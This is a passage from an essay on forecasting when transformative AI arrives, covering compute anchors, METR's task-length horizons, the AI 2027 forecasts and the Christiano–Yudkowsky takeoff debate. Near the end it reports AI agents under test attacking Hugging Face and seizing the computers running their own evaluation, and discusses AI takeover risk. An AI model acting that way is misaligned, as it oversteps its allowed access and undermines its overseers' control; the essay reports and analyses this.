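According to the same retrospective, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Their forecasts for spending and chip prices were close, but they left out the lengthening of training runs, which added somewhat to growth. Their largest error concerned algorithms, which they expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. The actual gain was about 200% a year, or a tripling, and on these figures the difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall. Compounded over ten years, a 30% annual gain makes compute 14 times as useful, while a yearly tripling makes it 59,000 times as useful.

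Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of the oldest, AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work directly on a target that nobody had reached. That adjustment explains part of the error, and the choice of task explains the rest. Matching AlexNet had become easy by 2019, and later research found much faster gains on harder tasks, which had more room for improvement.

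Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving still vary. By 2022, readers of Cotra's update were pointing to newer data in which efficiency doubled every year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the gain at about threefold a year, counting improvements in training data as well as in methods. According to Astral Codex Ten, measured rates differ by a factor of ten depending on the difficulty of the task. Epoch AI finds an even wider range for the price of using a finished model, which has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year for a fixed level of performance, depending on the level. These price drops don't measure efficiency alone, since they also reflect cheaper chips and competition, but they show how much a single "rate of progress" depends on the chosen benchmark. Threefold a year is a reasonable central estimate for language models, though nobody knows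 whether it holds for the skills AI still needs to reach human level.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that one bad input ruined an otherwise good forecast. It cites the *Takeoff speeds update*, in which Davidson's later model gives about 2030 when given Epoch AI's growth rates. But the growth rates explain only part of that change. Faster growth alone moved the forecast date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also had to cut the compute requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, a factor of 5,000. If his new figure is right, the original forecast was also wrong about the compute requirement.

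### Is there a threshold?

Compute has been a good guide to AI progress. Larger training runs have produced more capable models with some regularity, and forecasters who took this trend seriously in 2020 anticipated the data-centre boom. But this doesn't show that human-level AI will arrive at a particular number of FLOP, and the evidence for any such number is much weaker.

Developers have already passed Cotra's lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor. The largest training run that Epoch AI had listed was xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. If algorithms had tripled in efficiency each year since 2020, that run was equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP in Cotra's units, ten times her median for the lifetime anchor. Grok 4 did not transform society, which counts against an anchor that Cotra already thought unlikely. Her short-horizon figure was about a hundred times larger than that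 run's adjusted total, so the run is weak evidence about the anchors to which she gave the most weight.

Cotra had assumed that the data a model needs grows more slowly than its size. In 2022, DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that the two should grow in proportion to make the best use of compute. This raises the compute requirement and delays the forecast date if human-level AI must be as large as a brain. But if it only has to perform as well as a brain, developers can get there with a smaller model and less compute, so the date moves closer. Commenters on Cotra's update argued over which interpretation was right. Comparing AI with the brain can't settle the question, because brains face limits that computers don't, such as the length of a childhood.

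Later forecasters have tried to estimate the threshold in other ways. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* derives a bound from the scaling laws of neural networks. Crox started from existing systems, which have the advantage that people can test them. He assumed that the models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, then added the extra compute that Davidson's model requires to reach 100%. But Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data and considers values from 1% to 10%, and the extra compute needed for full automation is still a guess.

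## What do trends in AI task length predict?

Forecasts based on training compute need a threshold that nobody knows how to measure. Other forecasters start from what AI systems can already do. They measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, find the longest tasks each new model can manage, and extend the trend. Most of the data come from METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems. The best-known forecasts that use these data come from the AI Futures Project.

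### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They combined 66 new short tasks with two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench. The tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work, and most involved software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

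METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the work as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. AI models then attempt each task several times with the same instructions. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form:

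*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)*

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*, and *k* sets how steeply that chance falls as *t* grows. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two points put *k* at about 0.8. The same curve gives about 9 minutes for 90% success and half a minute for 99%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

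The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It is often mistaken for how long an AI can work on its own, but models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so short tasks don't add up to a long one.

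### How fast the horizon has grown

The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a revised task suite called Time Horizon 1.1. The new suite had 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14.

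| Model | Released | 50% horizon in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

Changing the tasks left the estimated doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, but shortened the estimate since 2023 from 165 days to 131 and the estimate since 2024 from 109 to 89. This happened because the estimates for GPT-4 went down and those for recent models went up. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. The speed-up since 2024 appears on both sets of tasks, so it is probably real, but the exact doubling time is much less certain than a figure like 89 days makes it seem.

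By May 2026, METR's test suite had few tasks hard enough for the latest models. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that month, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. Above 16 hours, the fitted curve therefore depends mainly on its assumed shape and on a few tasks whose difficulty was only estimated.

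METR published its next set of results on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing press coverage, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the added tasks are again estimates, so the week-long figure is probably less reliable than the figures for shorter tasks.

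### From hours to months

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. For its successors to reach a working month of 167 hours, about 14 times as long, the horizon must double 3.8 times (2^3.8 ≈ 14). Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings. The predicted dates depend on which trend we extend.

| Doubling time | Time to reach a working month | Time to reach a working year |
|---|---|---|
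| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 11 months | 22 months |
| 4 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | 27 months | 52 months |

If the reported November figures are right, task lengths of a working month are even closer. Going from a 40-hour week to a working month takes two doublings, or a little over seven months at the current rate.

All these dates are for 50% success. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, a gap of roughly 2.5 doublings. If later models have the same gap, the dates for 80% success would be seven months later on the fastest trend and 17 months later on the slowest.

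### AI 2027 and its critics

The AI Futures Project has used this kind of extrapolation to make a series of forecasts. In April 2025, it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) names the group's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, as the scenario's lead author.

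The forecast behind the scenario relied partly on METR's trend, but predicted that each doubling would probably take less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon reaches a working month after 13 months and a working year after 22, compared with 15 and 30 months if every doubling took four months. It becomes infinite after 40 months, because the shrinking doubling times add up to ten times the first one.

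That 40-month limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A horizon of only 12 seconds would reach infinity on the same day if its first doubling also took four months. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal made this a central objection to *AI 2027*. He argued that much of the early date came from the shape of the curve, that the curve fitted the historical data badly, and that *AI 2027* gave little justification for it.

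Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepted several of the technical criticisms and revised the model, but he still defended the upward bend. He argued that people who can finish a one-month project can usually finish a two-month one, so the later doublings may require fewer new skills than the early ones did. He also argued that an AI that could do anything a person can do would have no longest task, so its horizon would have to become infinite at some point.

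The reply makes an eventual bend plausible but gives little evidence of when it would start or how sharp it would be, and the date depends on both. Later data don't settle this. If doublings were getting steadily shorter, recent estimates of the doubling time should keep falling, but they have stayed at around three to four months since the speed-up in 2024. That looks more like a single step up than a continuing bend, although the changes to METR's tasks could hide a gradual one. A step could have come from companies putting much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of their computing budgets.

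### Later dates, then earlier ones

The group's later forecasts use several milestones that are easy to confuse. An automated coder fully automates the coding in an AI project, meaning that the company running the project would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher can take over all AI research, meaning that the company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

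In December 2025, the group replaced its original method with the AI Futures Model. The new model used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, then simulated how automation would speed up further research. The model's dates were later than those in the scenario. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

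These medians moved earlier within three months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. They had switched to METR's revised suite, added results from new models, and cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. This threshold is a judgement that can't be derived from measurements of task length. At a constant four-month doubling time, lowering it would by itself make his date about six months earlier.

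By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were openly unhappy with horizons as a basis for the forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people disagree strongly about the upward bend, which leads to very different dates. They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and preferred uplift. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast, they would extrapolate the extra 0.5. If that extra doubled every six months, engineers would be twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but someone still has to decide how much uplift amounts to an automated coder.

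The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
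| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The last row is for a harder milestone, so the forecasts changed by more than the difference in dates. In April, Lifland's median for automating coding was mid-2030. Seven months later, he expected AI to be able to take over all of AI research about three years earlier than that date. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

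### What the November forecast rests on

The trend in task length was no longer the main reason for the forecast. Its biggest single source was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026, and the other versions had given even lower probabilities.

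They then tried several ways of turning this into a date. A straight-line extrapolation of "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments and ideas to pursue) gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff reported in their own work gave mid-2028. Anthropic's published ratings of how much of its research AI handles pointed to late 2027. These dates roughly agree, but they are less independent than they look because several start from data about the same company over the same few months.

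The earliest date came from the group's own model. The group discarded every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and in the remaining futures the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The dates were later when the simulations also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. This method is reasonable if the model is basically sound. But the model had given the observation less than a 4% chance, so the model itself may be wrong, and the few remaining futures may match for the wrong reasons. The group looked for mistakes in the model but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. METR also said that it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's overall speed-up, and a true value near the bottom of that range would remove much of the reason for the update.

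Others who follow the field moved in the same direction, but less far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. They make the forecast to argue for such a slowdown, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies or governments did pause, a missed date would not show that the forecast was wrong. The assumption also makes the forecast hard to score, because people may disagree about how much of a delay was deliberate.

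### How accurate was *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* made specific predictions, and some of the early ones were clearly too fast. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's thread pointed out that the scenario's curve had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. No model came close to four hours by then. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on METR's revised suite, but only at the much easier 50% level. Another commenter noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was about 75% when the scenario had predicted 85%.

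Lifland and Kokotajlo published a fuller assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in February 2026. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. Overall, progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July 2026, preliminary analysis of newer data had raised the figure to about 75%. An event that the scenario placed two years ahead would take 37 months at 65% and 32 months at 75%.

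The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they combined them. Averaging within categories first gave between 58% and 66%. Treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this a worse indicator. They chose the less flattering method, so deliberate bias in their own favour is unlikely.

This is a good record by the standards of AI forecasting. *AI 2027* moderately overestimated progress, whereas the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated it. However, the grades cover only the period through 2025, when the scenario had AI improving steadily at a fast but familiar rate. They do not test its distinctive claim that progress then accelerates sharply because AI takes over the research.

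### Can we infer from task length that AI will replace researchers?

A model could have a very long horizon on METR's tasks and still be a poor substitute for a researcher. METR designs its tasks to include all the information needed and to be scored by a computer. The people it times have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time. Like exam-style benchmarks, the suite leaves out much of the messiness of real jobs. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rate was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

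The trend seems to extend beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer's interface, and found similar exponential growth. But the horizons differed greatly, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If two kinds of work improve at the same rate but one has a horizon a thousand times shorter, it is about ten doublings behind, or more than three years at a four-month doubling time.

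The forecast depends heavily on whether messy work is simply behind in this way or is improving more slowly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that it is improving more slowly. He compares extrapolations of METR's chart with records from OpenAI and Google, and finds that at 80% success the horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The horizon on these tasks is also much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, while METR's suite suggests a 50% horizon of about a week. Naam's comparison covers too few months to establish a long-term growth rate, but it does show that a benchmark horizon can't be read as the length of project that a company can hand over to agents.

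Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at the research group Epoch AI. She gave tasks from the group's own work to six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. None of the six met the group's standard for an employee.

The 50% success rate matters less when results are easy to check. If a programmer can test a result in a minute, an agent that succeeds half the time is very useful, because she can run it four times and keep a version that works. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 94%. In practice the chance is lower, because GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. When an agent's output is a plan for a six-month research programme, checking it may take as much skill as writing it.

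The newest models did worst at this kind of judgement. For its November results, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or takes months to confirm. Choosing a research direction has both problems. Training may therefore be extending the horizon on checkable tasks much faster than it improves the skills a superhuman AI researcher would need.

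This casts some doubt on the group's February 2027 date. In the median simulation that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. A model could be bad at designing evaluations and still choose good training experiments. But METR's researchers design evaluations for a living, so they are well placed to judge the models' designs. If models really had typical research taste by September, at least some of those designs should have been useful.

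## Has AI improved in jumps or steadily?

Extending a trend in computing power or task length works only if AI keeps improving in small steps. If a new system can be far better than the last one, the trend may look ordinary until it is too late to react.

Progress can be steep without coming in jumps. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the points next to it. Using the model the post describes, Davidson predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year.

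### Christiano's case for small steps

Christiano argued for continuity in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. His main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That system will be very useful, so people will already be using it widely. In a short post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that the disagreement over takeoff speed is mostly about what happens before powerful AI exists. He expected weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then.

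The argument depends on competition. If a half-competent AI engineer would earn its owner a fortune, many companies will try to build one, and they will make each improvement they can afford as soon as they find it. A project could leap far ahead only by discovering a large improvement that all its rivals had missed, despite their having the same financial incentive to find it.

Christiano measured takeoff by its effect on the economy. His test was whether world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. The version that AI Impacts quotes also requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Christiano expected AI that could produce growth of 50% a year to arrive before AI that could produce 100%, probably by years.

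Economic output is a convenient measure of AI progress but can be badly misleading. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of output and multiplies by five every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then rises by 7% in the first year, 22% in the second and 79% in the third, and more than triples in the fourth. The economy seems to go from normal to unrecognisable in about two years, even though the AI part grows at a constant rate.

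Kokotajlo instead objected that GDP is the wrong measure. In his view, the point that matters is when people can no longer change the outcome, and that could come before AI has much effect on output. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 70%, while Christiano put it at 30%.

### Yudkowsky's case for thresholds

Yudkowsky agreed that the causes of progress might change gradually but thought the effects could still be sudden. His best-known example is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two lineages separated only several million years ago, and their brains have much the same design, although the human brain is about three times as large. This is a small change by evolutionary standards, but only humans have developed the technology to reach the Moon, a difference in ability far out of proportion to the difference in brain size.

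He has also used the example of the first nuclear reactor, which started up in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split, on average, *k* more. If *k* is below one, a single fission leads to a total of

*1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)*

fissions. That is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Just above one, the sum has no limit and the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. An engineer who raised *k* by the same small amount each day would see little happen for a long time, and then a runaway reaction.

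Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee example was that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill in science or technology. Those skills did little for a chimpanzee's survival, so some easy improvements were still available when our ancestors began to benefit from such skills. But AI companies work on useful abilities all the time, so they would probably have made the easy improvements already.

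This seems to me a good answer to the claim that human evolution shows we should expect a leap in AI, but it doesn't rule one out. Companies only optimise for what they can measure and sell. An important ability, such as navigating an unfamiliar computer network without help, could improve as a side effect while everyone is paying attention to other abilities.

### The 2021 debate and the olympiad forecast

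Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this at length in late 2021, in written conversations they later published. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, because regulation and slow adoption would keep AI from affecting the economy much before then. He rejected the idea that growth would climb from 3% to 3,000% in a fast takeoff. Christiano thought investors would notice and fund such valuable technology long before it could kill everyone. Yudkowsky answered that investors often overlook an idea until someone shows that it works.

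Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a test because their views differed most about the final stretch before superintelligence, and both allowed for a wide range of ordinary progress before then. One of the few questions on which they gave clearly different odds was whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

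In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Yudkowsky and Christiano had both thought gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability that Christiano had. This is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Somebody who had trusted the two equally on such questions should now favour him by two to one.

The result is also better evidence of fast progress than of a jump, because people following the competition had already seen a slightly worse AI. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's system had scored 28 points, one short of the gold threshold, though it took up to three days on some problems.

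### Jumps in other technologies

We can also estimate the chance of a leap from how often other technologies have made one. AI Impacts looked for sudden advances in 37 technological trends and measured each advance in years of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten events that produced more than a century's worth of progress on at least one metric. Nuclear weapons did this for the energy released by a given weight of explosive, and the transatlantic telegraph did it for the speed of sending a message across the ocean.

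The ten jumps AI Impacts found in 37 trends show that technology does not always advance smoothly. They do not imply a 27% chance of a jump in AI, because AI Impacts chose some of its cases from suggestions of where a jump might have happened, so its sample contains more jumps than a random one would. Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the measure. The first transatlantic cable was a huge jump in communication between continents but a much smaller one in cable-making.

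Kokotajlo concluded that jumps are too uncommon for us to expect one by default, but common enough that we need to look at how AI itself works. I think the historical record can't support much more than that.

### Do abilities appear suddenly in larger models?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, described "emergent abilities", which larger language models have and smaller ones lack. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, were almost useless at three-digit addition, but performance jumped in the 13-billion-parameter version. If this is typical, extrapolating from small models could miss important abilities.

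Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these leaps come from the scoring. A common method gives credit only if the entire answer is right. If a model must produce ten digits and has the same, independent chance of getting each one right, its chance of a perfect answer is the chance for one digit raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each digit | Chance that all ten are right |
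|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column can rise smoothly while the right-hand one stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, the improvement looked gradual. They also found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

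Their explanation covers many of the reported cases, but probably not all. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain point, even when the tasks were graded with a smoother score.

All-or-nothing scoring is also often the right way to measure consequences. A program with one fatal error does not run, and an intruder who fails at the last of ten steps steals nothing. To see the danger coming, though, someone would have to track the success rate of each step rather than count successful break-ins.

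### A steady index and a sudden test result

The same thing happens with recent models. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The leading scores have risen as follows.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

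According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, by about 15 points a year. It climbed faster but did not jump. Rival companies have also stayed close together, as we would expect from Christiano's argument about competition. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on the index in November 2026.

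Progress looks very different on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that the best AI model scored 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. By early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

Much of the contrast arises because a test score can't go below 0% or above 100%. The odds of success are more helpful here. A score of 0.5% means odds of 1 to 199. If the odds triple every month, the score goes from 0.5% to 1.5%, 4%, 12%, 29% and 55% over five months. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in late July, four months after the launch. That score and GPT-6 Astra's in September are both almost exactly on this curve. Three scores are too few to establish a law, but they show that an apparent leap can be consistent with steady improvement, which in this case was very fast.

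Some of the gain may come from the software used with the model. On the day of the 62.7% result, the same model scored 99.9% with software that helped it keep track of earlier moves, using features OpenAI had designed.

The ECI averages over many skills, so it could stay on trend even if one important ability improved much faster. Its points also have no natural unit. The ECI has risen in roughly a straight line while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially over the same period, so whether progress counts as "steady" or "accelerating" depends partly on the scale.

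### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

The best recent candidate for a real jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes internal tests and isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates scores of about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's chart. The models came out two months apart, whereas a gain of eight points had previously taken about six months.

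Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration depends heavily on where the faster trend begins. If it starts at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.9 times as fast. If it starts one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3 times as fast. The higher estimate relies almost entirely on a single new model and a gap of two months, and it would have been much lower if Anthropic had announced the same model two months later.

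Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and said that AI assistance had not contributed significantly. It gave outside reviewers more detail but did not publish the evidence. Other observers suspected that the gains came from a larger training run. Either way, they look like a one-time improvement and not the start of a feedback loop.

Later releases support that reading. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. This is only a partial test, because Opus 4.7 may be a smaller model and there was no time to use Mythos Preview in building it. The public index is more informative. Growth of 15 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 would have led to about 166 by September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

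Forecasting AI Futures also worked out what would happen if the faster rate continued, though it called this unlikely. The jump implied a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, and doubling every month would have taken the horizon past 11,000 hours by the end of the year. In November, press reports of METR's results gave the newest models a time horizon of about one working week. The post's main judgement, that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, has held up well.

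Computer security is a partial exception. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a look back at the year since the book of that name was published, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability at the level of a nation state. An eight-point gain on an index gave little sign of that. AI had probably been getting better at most of the steps in hacking for some time, as in the ten-digit example, but the practical effect was sudden enough for Anthropic to start an emergency programme to protect important software. Hacking ability therefore seems to have developed steadily, as Christiano would expect, even though other people experienced it as a jump, as Yudkowsky would expect.

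### Where the debaters stand now

Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He told the audience that his most important point was that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make the odds of a takeover roughly even. He hopes developers will be more careful, but still considers the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies.

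A week later Christiano gave shorter-term figures in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026). He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He put the chance of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). His views have changed even more since 2023, when he told Patel there was a 15% chance by 2030, and 40% by 2040, of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy.

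He says all these numbers are subjective. Mother Jones calls the idea that AI could overthrow a government by May 2027 an outlier, even among people who worry about such things.

Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying that the most obvious error in his past predictions was that things moved "way faster" than he anticipated. He changed his mind because of METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic and AI's performance in mathematics and computer science research. He thinks mathematics advanced more in October than in the previous decade. He has not adopted Yudkowsky's idea of a sudden threshold.

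In his second lecture he asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he called machine learning messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but said it attracts far more money and attention. He now puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from a half in September, and admits that the data behind this estimate deserve little confidence. The comparison with mathematics is the weakest part of his case, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while a large training experiment can take weeks.

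Progress would still be continuous in the future he fears. He thinks we could get ten years of AI progress in a single year, which at the recent rate would be about 150 points on the ECI. That is over 12 points a month, more than the difference between o1 and GPT-5. But a company that finished a new model every week would gain only about three points each time.

Steady progress was supposed to be reassuring because smaller failures would come before the disastrous one. Christiano thinks such failures have now happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face and took control of the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks the incident followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. But such warnings help only if there is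 time to act on them. He wants companies to slow down now, before progress is at its fastest, because their security and risk management are not yet good enough to let them stop safely later.

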